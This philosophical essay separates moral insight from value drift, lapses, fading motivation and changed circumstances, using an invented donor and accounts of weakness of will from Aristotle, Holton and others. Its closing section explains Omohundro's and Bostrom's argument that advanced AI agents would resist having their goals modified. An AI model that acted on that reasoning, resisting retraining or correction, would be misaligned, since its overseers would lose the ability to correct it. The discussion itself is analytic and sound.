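# Moral insight or loss of one's values: how to tell learning from drift and from lapses

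## What can lie behind giving up a value

People's values change over a lifetime. They lose a faith, go back to eating meat, leave a political party or stop giving money away, and when asked why, they often say they have learned better. Whether that is true is partly a question for ethics, the study of what matters, and partly one for metaethics, which includes the study of what it means to be right or wrong about what matters. A value here is something a person considers worth pursuing or honouring for its own sake, and by which she judges her own conduct.

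Ana, an invented donor, pledges at 22 to give 10 percent of her income to global health for the rest of her working life. She reasons that distance does not weaken a stranger's claim, so if she ought to help a sick child next door when it takes little sacrifice, she ought to help one four thousand miles away. Twelve years later she has a daughter and a mortgage, and she gives 600 of the 60,000 she earns a year, or 1 percent. When an old friend asks about the pledge, she says that family comes first.

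That description leaves open what happened to her. At least five histories fit it, down to the remark about family.

### Five histories of one donor

Suppose that Ana changed her mind when her daughter was a year old, after reading and arguing her way through the case for partiality, the view that a person may, and sometimes must, give more weight to the interests of those close to her than to the equal interests of strangers. She found a step she had missed at 22, when she treated a parent's love as a bias that a fair-minded person corrects for. She came to think that a parent who gives her own child's interests no more weight than other children's has misunderstood what she owes her child. She still thinks that distance itself is irrelevant, but she no longer thinks it is the only difference between her daughter and a stranger.

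If she is right, this is *moral insight*, a change of values that comes from understanding better what matters. Philosophers disagree about what "better" means here. Some take it to mean closer to the truth about morality, others closer to what Ana herself would endorse if she knew more, and some doubt that it means much more than that she approves of the change from her present point of view. If the arguments for partiality are bad and she accepted them in good faith, she has made an honest mistake, which is neither insight nor any of the cases that follow.

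In another version of the case, Ana's values change first and she finds arguments later. At 25 she joined a firm where people earned well and talked about schools and skiing. The first time a colleague mentioned what he had paid for a kitchen, she converted the sum into malaria nets. A few years later she had stopped doing this. Her concern had faded, as a smell does for someone who stays in the room, and giving a tenth began to seem a slightly odd thing for an adult to do. She turned to the considerations about family only when the friend asked. This is *value drift*, a change of values caused by something that has no bearing on their merit, such as habit, company or comfort. Her colleagues' expensive kitchens are no evidence about what she owes to strangers. Her stated reasons may match, word for word, those of the Ana who argued her way to partiality, but here they came after the change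 and did not cause it.

Ana may also not have changed her mind at all. She may still think she ought to give the tenth and plan to set up the transfer in January, but then the boiler breaks, and after that there is the summer to pay for. A *lapse* is a failure to act on a value that the person still holds. Its best-known form is weakness of will, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes as acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgement. ("Better judgement" here means only the agent's view of which option is best overall, and that view may be a poor one.) This definition excludes someone who forgets the transfer, because they don't withhold it intentionally, and someone under a compulsion, because they don't act freely. "Lapse" is a slightly broader term than "weakness of will", since Ana may often put off giving without ever deciding against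 it. In either case, "family comes first" is an excuse, as she partly knows.

Ana may instead be worn out. She believes everything she believed at 22 and could make the case to her friend more skilfully than she could then. But after two years of broken sleep and a decade of appeals about preventable deaths, the belief no longer moves her to donate. This is *fading motivation*, in which a person still affirms a value but is no longer moved by it as before. In a lapse, something else, such as the boiler or the holiday, motivates her more strongly than the value does. In fading motivation, the value barely motivates her even when little competes with it. A standing order might be all that the procrastinator needs, while the exhausted donor may need a rest before anything else helps. An argument would help neither of them, because both already accept its conclusion.

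The boundary between fading motivation and drift is disputable. Some philosophers hold that valuing something consists partly in being disposed to act for it. On that view, if a value no longer motivates Ana at all, she no longer holds it, whatever she tells her friend, and fading motivation is an early stage of losing it. Others think that a depressed or exhausted person can still value what she cannot currently bring herself to pursue. The second view seems closer to how people talk about their own exhaustion, at least while they still want the feeling back, whereas if Ana's values had drifted, she would not think anything was missing.

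Last, Ana's daughter falls ill, and treatment costs 5,400 a year, which is the whole gap between the tenth and the hundredth. This is a case of *changed circumstances*, in which the values are the same but new facts call for different conduct or make the old conduct harder. If Ana always thought that a parent should meet a child's urgent needs first, but had no child at 22, she is doing what her values have required all along. If she thinks she should still find the 5,400 somewhere, and finds it very hard, changed circumstances shade into a lapse, though few people would hold it against her.

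Actual pledges allow for this. *How permanent is a giving pledge?*, guidance from Giving What We Can, an organisation that collects pledges much like Ana's, describes the pledge as a promise to make seriously and with every expectation of keeping it. A person can still revoke it, for instance after serious unforeseen circumstances. Giving What We Can's *What happens if I acquire a disability* says that members who can no longer work and so have no income can regard the pledge as fulfilled if they give 1% of their spending money. Ana still draws a salary, so that provision would not cover her, and her gift of 1% looks like a broken promise. But since the same percentage can fulfil someone else's pledge, the size of a donation is a poor guide to the donor's values.

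### Facts, means and rankings

A change of factual belief can also produce the same conduct, and people easily mistake it for a change of values. Suppose Ana learns from a careful trial that the programme she has funded for ten years does nothing for its patients. Her value is that strangers' needs count in full. Giving to this programme was only a means, so the value now requires her to send the 6,000 somewhere better, not to keep it. Giving a hundredth would follow only from a much more sweeping belief, such as that hardly any charity in global health does any good. If she sincerely believed that, she would still have the values she had at 22, and she would start giving again if someone showed her a programme that worked. If the good news left her unmoved, or she raised the standard of proof each time, that would suggest that her belief about charities was never what held her back.

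Whether someone has given up a value depends partly on how the value is described. If Ana's value had been "I give a tenth", almost any drop in her giving would count as a departure from it. But if her value is concern for strangers regardless of distance, she can still hold it after changing charities or leaving a well-paid job for badly paid work in a clinic.

A value can also survive but rank lower than it did. Ana at 34 may hold that strangers matter a good deal and that her daughter matters more. She still cares about everything she cared about before, but the order may have changed. That would count as a change of values, since values guide conduct mostly when they compete. It is hard to tell whether the order did change, because at 22 she had no child and may never have made the comparison. If she would have put her own child first even then, she is applying an old ranking for the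 first time, and only her circumstances have changed. Her values have changed if at 22 she would have sincerely said that her own child should get no special weight.

### How the kinds mix

Few people fit one of these histories and no other. Often one kind of change prepares the way for the next.

The most common sequence may be from lapse to drift. At 29 Ana misses a year of giving, fully meaning to make it up, and then she misses the next year too. Every reminder from the charity now makes her feel like someone who does not do what she believes. She could end that discomfort by paying what she owes or by ceasing to believe that she owes it, and the second is much cheaper. At 31 she reads an essay in defence of partiality and finds it surprisingly good. By 34 she no longer thinks that she should give a tenth, so not giving no longer counts as a lapse. A friend who met her only then would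 find her perfectly sincere. But she lost the value because she had failed to act on it and found being in arrears unpleasant, which has no bearing on whether strangers have a claim on her.

Changed circumstances can also lead someone to give up a value, with even less drama. The daughter's treatment takes the money for two years, and then she recovers. By then the family has got used to not giving because of her illness, and the habit continues after she is well. Ana never decides to stop giving, but the family spends the 5,400 on a car.

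Motherhood is a hard case because the change it brings could be insight or drift. Becoming a mother is not an argument, but it might still teach Ana something about what people owe to those they love that no amount of reading at 22 could have taught her. The change would then have a good claim to be insight. Or it might create an attachment so strong that she no longer notices the needs of strangers. That would be a sudden and very large drift, though she could easily describe it in flattering terms. Her feelings could be the same in both cases. Under the definitions, the dispute is about whether the experience bears on the merit of the value or merely pushes against it, but they don't settle it. Many people foresee that having a child will change what they care about and willingly go ahead, but consenting in advance to a change that no argument will bring about does not make that change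 a discovery.

People can also reach a view in a bad way and later be able to defend it. Suppose that Ana drifted into partiality among her colleagues, and that at 36, stung by her friend's question, she examines the view properly, looks for the best objections and finds that it stands up. She came to the view by drift, but her present grounds for holding it may be good. "Drift" and "insight" describe the change, so showing that someone drifted to a conclusion does not refute it. It does remove one reason for trusting the conclusion, namely that the person reached it by thinking.

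### Where the words come from

Some of this vocabulary comes from speculation about artificial agents rather than from discussions of charity. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification, since a system with different goals would stop serving its current ones. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, uses the term "goal preservation" for preventing such changes over time, with a possible exception for changes the agent would approve of under its current goals. He sees the same aim in human institutions such as marriage vows, to which Giving What We Can also compares its pledge.

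A *failure of goal preservation*, then, is the loss or replacement of a goal, judged from the standpoint of that goal. Tomasik remarks that medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion and equality between the sexes. Judged by the peasants' values, this change is a failure of goal preservation, though many people today would call it progress. Similarly, from the standpoint of the concern Ana had at 22, the reader of philosophy and the habituated colleague have both lost the goal, unless that concern allowed for revision by good arguments. The Ana who merely puts off the transfer still has the goal but is neglecting it.

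"Value drift" also seems to have started in writing about AI. The entry *Value drift* on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, applies the term to both people and AI systems, and to changes from nearly any cause, including personal growth. By this definition, insight is a kind of drift. The term then spread among effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. They had noticed that committed friends sometimes stopped giving or disappeared. They distinguished value drift, an internal change in someone's values or motivation, from *lifestyle drift*, an external change in circumstances that makes the values harder to put into practice, as when someone commits the money to a larger house or a lavish wedding.

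Ana's mortgage and her daughter's illness would both count as lifestyle drift on this scheme, although she chose the house and did not choose the illness. A taste for larger houses may also be the first sign that a person's values have begun to change. Value drift, the internal category, is just as mixed. Effective altruists who draw this distinction use both terms for changes that eliminate most of the good a person could have expected to do, so an Ana who accepts a sound argument for partiality and an Ana who goes numb among her colleagues have both undergone value drift. That may be the right way to count for someone forecasting donations ten years ahead, because the money isn't donated in either case, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether Ana has learned anything.

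The contrast between moral insight and a failure of goal preservation comes from a discussion of how people who doubt that objective moral truths exist can still think an argument has taught them something. The proposed answer relies on idealized values, which are roughly what a person would value if she were wiser and better informed.

Effective altruists have also criticized how their own movement talks. They object that people say "value drift" only of changes they dislike. A donor who gives up on effective giving is said to have drifted, while a newcomer who drops her old priorities to join is said to have recognized what matters. They add that the same habit confuses leaving a community with leaving a value. Someone who stops donating because she took a pay cut to work directly for a charity has given up neither her concern nor her effort. Defenders reply that these conversations take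 place among people who share a commitment and naturally worry about losing it, and that careful writers do say that drift can be for the better. That explains the habit, but once "drift" carries disapproval, anyone who applies the word to Ana judges her before looking at how she changed.

Defining drift by its cause avoids this, because the same test then applies to making the pledge and to abandoning it. Ana at 22 may have worked through the argument about distance and found nothing wrong with it. Or she may have pledged because everyone she admired that spring was signing up, and only accepted the argument afterwards. In that case she drifted into giving a tenth, and part of the change in her by 34 may have been their influence wearing off.

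## The view that a lapse shows in judgement, regret and broken resolutions

The oldest way to tell these cases apart is by what the person still judges best, regardless of what caused the behaviour. A man who has gone back to drink has lapsed if he still thinks he should stay sober. If he now thinks his old standard was mistaken, his values have changed, and it makes sense to ask whether he has learned anything. Aristotle drew roughly this distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics* in the fourth century BC, and philosophers who write about weakness of will still debate his account.

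His main examples concern bodily pleasures. Suppose two men regularly drink too much at dinner. One, whom English translators call self-indulgent, does so by choice, for the sake of the pleasure itself, and believes that this is how to live. The other, the weak-willed or "incontinent" man, thinks he should stop at the second cup but drinks four. They behave the same way at the table, but afterwards the weak-willed man regrets what he did, while the self-indulgent man stands by it.

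Aristotle concludes in Book 7 that there is more hope for the weak-willed man than for the self-indulgent one, though he first raises a puzzle that suggests the opposite. Someone who drinks too much from conviction might stop if a friend persuaded him that he was wrong, but the weak-willed man already believes he is wrong and drinks anyway. Aristotle applies to him the proverb that if a man chokes on water, there is nothing left to wash it down with. Later, Aristotle compares vice to dropsy or consumption, which never let up, and weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes in attacks. Between attacks, the weak-willed man can see what he should do and work on doing it. Vice, Aristotle writes, "is unconscious of itself", so the self-indulgent man has no such intervals.

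Breaking a resolve isn't always weakness, though. Aristotle's example is Neoptolemus in Sophocles' play *Philoctetes*. Odysseus persuades the young man to trick a crippled archer out of his bow with a lie, and Neoptolemus goes along until he can no longer bear it and tells the truth. Aristotle concedes that Neoptolemus gave up his resolve for the sake of a pleasure, but a noble one, since he found honesty noble. Aristotle also describes opinionated people, who enjoy winning arguments so much that they will not change their minds. He thinks they resemble the weak-willed more than the self-controlled, because they too act for pleasure. So whether someone did well depends on what she had resolved to do and what moved her to keep to it or give it up, not just on whether she kept to it.

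### What regret can miss

Regret alone is not a reliable sign of a lapse, because it can outlive the value behind it. People often treat it as one, assuming that former vegetarians who feel bad about eating lamb last night have lapsed and that those who feel fine have changed their values. But a woman who left a strict church after long thought may feel guilty for years whenever she works on a Sunday, and she has not lapsed, because she is quite sure that there is nothing wrong with it.

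A lack of regret is even less informative. Neither Neoptolemus, who told the truth, nor the contented drinker regrets what he did. Aristotle can tell them apart because he is confident about which pleasures are noble. Someone who went back to eating meat and wants to know whether she discovered something or lost something can't rely on Aristotle's confidence, and she may feel equally at peace in either case.

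Desire can also change what a person judges best. This difficulty doesn't arise in Aristotle's example of the two drinkers, because neither drinker's judgement changes. Suppose that a man decides in the afternoon to drink nothing at dinner. When the waiter comes round, the man thinks that one glass will do no harm and that he has had a hard week, and by the time he drinks he is doing what he thinks best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines weakness of will as acting against one's better judgement, and by that definition he is not weak-willed. He will regret the glass if his afternoon view returns the next day, but not if it never returns. So the more thoroughly desire has changed someone's judgement, the less likely he is to feel the regret that would mark his action as a lapse.

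### Resolutions and judgement shift

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), the philosopher Richard Holton starts with a man who finds every argument for giving up meat convincing but goes on eating it. If the man has repeatedly vowed to stop, and succumbs each time to a rare steak, we would call him weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he has never intended to stop and never will, there is something odd and even culpable about him, but "weak" seems the wrong word. Both versions of the man act against their better judgement, but only the one who keeps vowing breaks a resolution, and Holton thinks weakness of will consists in breaking resolutions.

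A resolution, in his sense, is an intention formed to hold out against inclinations that a person expects to have later. Ordinary intentions settle a question so that people can get on with their plans, and someone who intends to eat at one restaurant and then prefers another is at worst fickle. Someone who resolves to work this evening thinks that working would be best, and even wants to work now, but knows that by eight o'clock she will want something else more. By resolving to work, she tries to protect her present judgement from that later desire.

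Holton allows that temptation sometimes simply overpowers a judgement, but in his later book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* he claims that it normally changes the judgement itself (Liberman 2016, *Reconsidering Resolutions*). He calls this judgement shift and traces much of it to people's wish to think well of themselves. For example, a smoker foresees that she will probably have the cigarette and, like Ana in arrears, ends her discomfort by dropping the belief that she should refrain. This is bad reasoning, but it lets her make sense of what she is about to do.

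If that is right, a tempted person cannot rely on her judgement to resist, because the temptation is affecting that judgement. She can instead refuse to reopen the question. She doesn't have to forget about cigarettes, and she needs to notice when she is reaching for one. She can remind herself of her resolution, and even of her reasons for it, while keeping it in force. Reconsidering it means suspending it while she decides again, which Holton compares to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate to feel the force of the water. On this view, a person is weak-willed when she unreasonably revises a resolution in response to the inclinations she formed it to defeat. The man at dinner was weak-willed in this sense, even though he thought the glass was a good idea as he drank it.

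As evidence of judgement shift, Holton cites three studies of 158 third-graders by the psychologists Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller (1983). A child could have a less attractive reward at once or a more attractive one after a wait. Karniol and Miller suspected that children stop waiting mainly because the better reward comes to seem less valuable as the wait goes on. In the first study, children who had the better reward in front of them valued it less after ten minutes than at the start. The second study found this fall only in children who had initially valued the two rewards almost equally. The third measured how long children waited when the rewards were more or less alike and more or less conspicuous. Holton takes the research to show that when the two options are close in value, dwelling on the benefits of holding out makes people more likely to give in, because those benefits look smaller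 under temptation. When holding out is worth much more, dwelling on its benefits seems to strengthen their resolve.

This is decent evidence that people can come to value something less while they are trying to hold out for it. It is weaker evidence about values in general, because a child who goes off a sweet over ten minutes has changed a preference and need not have changed her mind about how to behave. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* offers a rival explanation for giving up in experiments of this kind, based on the fact that people often don't know how long a wait will last. In several everyday domains, the longer people have waited, the longer they expect the rest of the wait to be, and given such beliefs the best strategy is to wait for a while and then stop. A child who gives up after some minutes may therefore have learned something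 about the wait. That would not directly explain why she values the sweet less, although a child who rates a sweet while still waiting for it may be rating the wait as well.

### When it is reasonable to think again

The word "unreasonable" in Holton's definition matters, because someone who kept every resolution whatever happened would be stubborn. Holton does not try to say exactly when reconsidering is reasonable, but his examples suggest some signs that it is. One sign is that the resolution was trivial and the desire against it is justifiably strong. A man who resolves to go two days without water, to see what it feels like, should drink if he is desperately thirsty after one. Another is that circumstances have changed so much that the resolution no longer serves its purpose. A person who has agreed to return a favour should normally do so without reconsidering, but should think again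 if something far more important comes up or if she realizes that it would be wrong.

Two further conditions matter for changes of values. The first, which Holton credits to the philosopher Alison McIntyre, is that breaking a resolution shows weakness only if the person gives in to the kind of inclination she made it to resist. If she resolved to get up at six because she expected to feel lazy, and stays in bed one morning to comfort a frightened child, she has not given in to laziness. The second is that a person who becomes convinced that her resolution rested on a false premise can drop it without weakness, even if her new conviction is unreasonable, so long as it isn't a rationalization set off by the desires she had resolved to resist. This last requirement is sensible, but much depends on it, since the man at dinner would also claim to have noticed that one glass does no harm. Experiments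 on motivated reasoning bear on whether he could have caught himself rationalizing.

It is also puzzling how a resolution can change what is reasonable. Holton imagines a young smoker who has good reason to give up soon, but no reason to do so today rather than next week. This morning's cigarette is fine if she has resolved to stop next week, but not if she has resolved to stop today. She seems to have created a reason just by resolving, and if that were possible, people could justify any action by first intending it. Holton replies that her resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question. Once she has reopened it, the resolution is only one consideration among many and may well be outweighed.

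People sensibly treat other plans the same way, though it can sound like a trick. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, a set of lecture notes, describes a ship's commander who knows only roughly where an attack is coming from. He could wait, calculate the exact position and use a single missile. Instead he plans a barrage, because he expects more attacks and wants his attention free for them. He would revise the plan if he thought about it further, and he is right not to reconsider it.

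Holton's defence of willpower is ultimately pragmatic. He argues that people who have it do better at achieving their long-term goals. The evidence for this has weakened since he wrote. The best-known findings, from the marshmallow studies, link a child's ability to wait for a treat with success in adolescence. Watts (2018) repeated that research, focusing on children whose mothers had not completed college, and found a link with achievement at 15 that was only half as large as in the original studies. Adjusting for family background, early cognitive ability and home environment reduced it by another two thirds. Willpower may still be useful, but the marshmallow studies do not show that people who keep their resolutions live better by their own standards.

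Holton's later book describes a resolution as two intentions, one to act in a certain way and one not to let the first be deflected. Liberman thinks such resolutions would not work. She asks why a temptation strong enough to overcome the first intention would not also overcome the second. Temptation makes it seem that there is a reason to do the tempting thing. If the only rational way to do it is to reconsider the resolution first, there will seem to be an equally good reason to reconsider. She suggests replacing the second intention with a desire. Her objection seems a real problem for Holton's account of how resolutions work, but less of one for his definition of weakness, since people do sometimes resist temptation, however they manage it.

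Other critics think Holton concedes too much to the person who has already reconsidered. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) sketches an argument that acting on one's new judgement can be irrational even then, because one's resolute self disagrees with it and that disagreement may be a reason to distrust it. That seems right at a dinner party, because one had the same information and a clearer head when making the resolution that afternoon. It is less obvious for someone who has learned a good deal in the meantime, since disagreement with a person who knows less is a weak reason for doubt.

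Philosophers also dispute whether Holton has described weakness of will at all. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019), which draws on Aristotle, treats acting against one's judgement as the central failure and the broken resolution as a failed attempt to deal with it. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, May and Holton report experiments on how people ordinarily use the phrase. They conclude that Holton's earlier account was not quite right either, because ordinary usage depends on several factors at once. The label matters little here, since someone who has broken a resolution while still holding the value behind it has lapsed on any of these accounts. The hard cases are those in which the person's judgement changed as well.

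### Regret at the end of the plan

Michael Bratman, whose work on intention Holton builds on, gives regret a more useful role in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005). He considers someone who enjoys wine with dinner but also wants to work afterwards, so she has a policy of drinking only one glass. In the middle of dinner, she briefly ranks having two glasses, just this once, above having one. Bratman assumes that she does reconsider, so Holton's advice comes too late. The remaining question is why she should follow the policy rather than her present ranking.

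Bratman thinks that normally she shouldn't stick to her policy once her evaluation has changed. People form policies on the basis of what they value, so holding on to one after that would usually be "policy worship". He makes an exception here because she can foresee that she will be glad later if she sticks with one glass and will regret it if she takes the second. Holton's lecture notes state this *no-regret condition* in two clauses: at the end of the plan, the person would be glad to have stuck to it, and would regret it if she had not. Bratman argues that someone who makes plans already cares about how she will see things later, so the regret she expects can take away the authority of her preference at dinner.

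This improves on the simple regret test because it no longer matters whether the person feels bad while she gives in. But the outcome now depends on her temperament, as Holton shows with the case of Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara. When he is with either woman, he is convinced that she is the one and vows undying commitment, until he next sees the other. Everyone involved would be better off if he kept one of his vows. But if Yuri is easily contented, he will be happy with whichever woman he ends up with, so he would not regret breaking a vow. If he is gloomy, he will have regrets either way, so he would not be glad to have kept it. The condition fails in both cases, although he has excellent reason to hold to a commitment.

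Edward Hinchman also rejects Bratman's version. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), he keeps the idea of looking back from a later point, but the person now asks whether the self who acted was right to trust the self who formed the intention. Hinchman (2017) adds that a person who commits herself expects her later self to be "swept along" by a story about her life in which the commitment has a place. Trust seems closer than gladness to what concerns people when they review an old vow, since they may be content with how things turned out and still wonder how they could have taken their younger self's word for it. But people can lose trust in a younger self who was right, and the story that sweeps them along may be a bad one.

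### Giving up for lack of hope

In the cases so far, a desire has pulled the person away from what she resolved to do. People who give up something difficult often have no such desire. Morton and Paul (2018) argue in *Grit* that they tend to quit because they have stopped believing that more effort will bring success. A campaigner whose bill has failed in parliament six times may have no wish to do anything else, but she can't see a seventh attempt going differently, and she may be right. Morton and Paul insist that such setbacks are evidence that more effort may fail, so a person who perseveres needs what they call epistemic resilience, a way of staying confident despite bad news.

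Morton and Paul propose that someone who has taken on a long and difficult goal may reasonably want stronger evidence of failure than an outsider would before she gives up hope. She may not ignore the evidence, however, and they think that many displays of grit are irrational. How much evidence is enough depends partly on her circumstances, and they hold that such resilience may make no sense under severe material scarcity or oppression. A person without savings may lose her home by trying for another year, and if institutions put her at a disadvantage, her failures are less likely to be bad luck.

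*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that this leaves her with one way of assessing her chances before she commits herself and a more lenient one afterwards, and that it is unclear how the two fit together. It also faults Morton and Paul for neglecting freedom. The campaigner's success depends partly on whether she keeps going, and because that is for her to decide, she can't simply predict it from the record. This is a fair point about effort, but it has less force where the outcome depends on other people, as a vote in parliament does.

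If the campaigner gives up because she has good evidence that she will fail, she still holds the value but has changed her mind about what she can do for it. Giving up need not be a lapse, since her value may not require her to persist in a hopeless attempt. If she gives up too soon, she has too little confidence, and more willpower would not have cured that.

### When the judgement stays and the feeling goes

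Fading motivation is a problem for a view that identifies lapses by the person's judgement, because the judgement has not changed and there may be no rival desire either. Holton (2009), in *Akrasia & Desire*, distinguishes two aspects of desire, being motivated to do something and judging it best. Can a person have one entirely without the other?

In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker lists tiredness, illness, apathy and despair among the things that can leave a person less and less drawn to what he still takes to be good. One of his examples is a politician who in his youth cared about suffering people all over the world and worked to help them. In middle age he concerns himself only with his family and friends. He knows he could still do a lot for others but no longer wants to.

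In *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999), Sigrún Svavarsdóttir describes a man, Patrick, who could help a victim of political persecution at no apparent risk. When a friend tells him that he has a moral obligation to help, he readily agrees but can't be bothered to do it. It seems possible that Patrick means what he says, though he may also be insincere. Svavarsdóttir argues that anyone who wants to rule out his sincerity in advance needs to justify doing so.

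Motivational internalists hold that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) defends a moderate version, on which a person who judges that it is right to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Smith starts from the observation that in good and strong-willed people, motivation reliably follows a change of mind. Suppose a friend convinces such a person, just before an election, that she should vote for the other party. She will now be motivated to vote for it. If judgement and motivation were separate, Smith says, something would have to link them, and the obvious candidate is a general desire to do whatever is right. But good people care directly about their children, or about justice, and someone who cared only about doing the right thing as such would be making a fetish of it. Svavarsdóttir replies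 that a person can have the general desire and also care directly about particular people. That seems true of many conscientious people, and it greatly weakens the charge.

A doctor who has worked in refugee camps for eight years may feel nothing when the next posting comes up, although she still thinks she ought to go. Stocker and Svavarsdóttir can take her at her word. On their view, she has kept the judgement and lost the desire, and she need not have made any error of reasoning. Smith can also accept that she means it, but he must count her exhaustion, like depression, as a failure of practical rationality. A stricter internalist, who allows no exception for irrationality, would have to say that she no longer really thinks she ought to go.

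Smith's view has the practical advantage of giving an observer something to look for. If the doctor's motivation returns after six months of sleep, that fits her having held the judgement throughout. If she is rested, cheerful and energetic about everything else but still unmoved by the camps, exhaustion becomes a less plausible explanation, and Smith would have reason to doubt that she still holds the judgement. On the opposing view, she might simply have become like Patrick. But that view allows a person to hold a value for thirty years without it ever affecting what she does, and it is then hard to see how holding the judgement differs from being willing to repeat a sentence.

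### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave to escape is theft, and his conscience torments him as they approach free territory. He resolves to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe to do it. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. When two armed men ask Huck about the man on the raft, he can't bring himself to give Jim up, so he lies. Afterwards he reproaches himself for being too weak to do what he believes is right.

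Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), reads this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Every reason Huck can state favours betraying Jim, and he has only his feelings against it. Bennett thinks people should be ready to correct their principles in the light of their sympathies, but he does not conclude that they should always follow their feelings. Sympathy can fail when someone is tired or frightened, and good principles may then help her act well.

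Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999), call such cases *inverse akrasia*: a person acts against his better judgement and does better for it. They think Huck deserves praise, because his lie expresses concerns that are as deeply his own as anything his conscience tells him. His lie was more than luck, because he sympathised with a friend who would lose his freedom, and that loss is part of what makes betraying Jim wrong. If cowardice had kept him from speaking, he would merely have been lucky, since cowardice has nothing to do with why the betrayal would be wrong.

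Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, discusses people who are strong-willed in acting against their better judgement, and argues that strength of will is not simply a virtue. So judgement is a fair guide to whether someone has lapsed, but a lapse may be an improvement. Huck judged himself by the slaveholders' code, so he did fail to act on a value he still held. He may also have begun to understand something he could not yet put into words, and we would miss this if we looked for moral insight only where judgement has changed.

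### From an evening to a working life

Most of the cases that support Holton and Bratman last a single evening. A person judges calmly before the second glass, has distorted judgement for an hour, and returns to the calm judgement the next morning. Since the earlier and later judgements agree, there is reason to discount the one in between. When someone's values change over ten years, the earlier judgement may never return. If it doesn't, and an inclination caused the change, the lapse has become drift, as it did when Ana fell into arrears.

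In his other argument for willpower, Bratman holds that an attitude speaks for a person to the extent that it organizes her thought and action over time. A preference for two glasses over one, just this once, organizes almost nothing, so her one-glass policy has the better claim to represent where she stands. But when a nun leaves her order at 40, her new view goes on to guide where she lives and what work she does. By Bratman's own criterion, it may speak for her as much as the vow she took at 20.

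Nor does it help much to ask what she will regret at the end of the plan. If she leaves and has a family, she may well be glad of it at 80. If she stays, she may be glad of that. Each choice would help to form the woman who later approves of it, which puts her in the position of the contented Yuri. And while refusing to reconsider is cheap for an evening, someone who did so for forty years would shut out good arguments along with temptations. The rule could perhaps be adapted. She might decline to reopen the question in a bad week and set aside a quiet time every few years to do it properly. This would protect her from passing moods, though not from a slow change that is still there whenever she sits down to think. (Devices that bind a later self raise a separate issue, since they work whether or not she still agrees.)

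The procrastinating Ana is easy to classify on this view. Her delay is a lapse for Aristotle and, if she keeps dropping a resolution to pay, weakness of will for Holton. The other cases depend largely on why she made the pledge. If she made it at 22 because she expected to grow fond of comfort, then giving it up for a better kitchen is weakness of will, even if she has since come to think a tenth excessive and regrets nothing. She probably did not make it to resist love for a daughter, so giving way to that love would not be weakness in Holton's sense. Dropping the pledge because she had found a missing step in her old argument would not be weakness either, unless she found it because she wanted the money. But the Ana who argued her way to partiality and the Ana who drifted there now make the same judgement with equal calm, and neither that judgement nor their lack of regret shows whether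 partiality is right.

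## The view that no standpoint is privileged

Perhaps no fact settles whether a change in someone's values is insight or drift. On one view, the earlier self calls the change drift because it sees someone abandoning what matters, the later self calls the same change insight because it sees someone finally grasping what matters, and neither has the authority to correct the other.

Anyone who calls a change of values better or worse has to judge it by some values. The change is a loss by the old values, since the person now does less for what she used to care about, and a gain by the new ones. A friend who tries to settle the matter judges by her own values, which only adds a third standpoint. If a soldier becomes a pacifist at 40 and a pacifist enlists at 40, each may say he has learned what really matters. If the later self's word were enough, both men would be right, although they now contradict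 each other, and if the earlier self's word were enough, both would have changed for the worse.

Tracing a change in values to causes like habit or comfort doesn't settle whether it was drift, because people with different values disagree about which causes bear on a value's merit. Take a man who grew up among people who distrusted pleasure and who moves at 30 to a city where his friends eat well and take long holidays. His old self would say that comfort softened him, and would see the long dinners with friends as a temptation. His new self sees them as evidence, because he had never known what such dinners were like and so couldn't say how much they were worth.

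The view concerns only changes of values, so lapses and factual mistakes are still failures by the person's own standards.

### Why an agent would guard its goals

The earlier self's side of the argument is clearest in work on artificial agents. Omohundro starts from a system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. Suppose the system can rewrite its own software, or someone else proposes to rewrite it. The system first has to predict what it would do afterwards. With different goals it would pursue different things, perhaps for the rest of its existence. It can judge that future only by the goals it has now, so a future spent on something else scores badly, however well it would score by the new goals. The system therefore has a reason to resist the change.

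His example is a robot that only plays chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement, someone tries to change the robot's goals so that it will play checkers too, and it resists because it would then play less chess. A checkers robot would resist chess for the same reason. Each robot's resistance is evidence of what its goals are, but not that they are worth having. The argument fits the view that no standpoint is privileged because it gives neither robot a reason to think its own game is better.

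Omohundro allows for a few exceptions. A system might delete part of its goals to save storage space if it never expected to need that part. It might also give itself a desire to take revenge even to its own detriment, and let others see this desire to deter attackers. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. In all these cases, the system still uses its present goals to decide whether to make the change.

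Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds that the argument covers only final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns, much as a donor switches charities. He also notes that humans often seem happy to let their final values drift, perhaps often because they don't know exactly what those values are. Someone who doesn't like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Perhaps she already wanted to become a person who cares about somebody in that way. *AI prediction case study 5* criticizes Omohundro for offering no real evidence on the related question of whether humans would develop the same drives if they became superintelligent. The argument is therefore doubtful as a description of how people behave, though it may still be right about what reasons they have.

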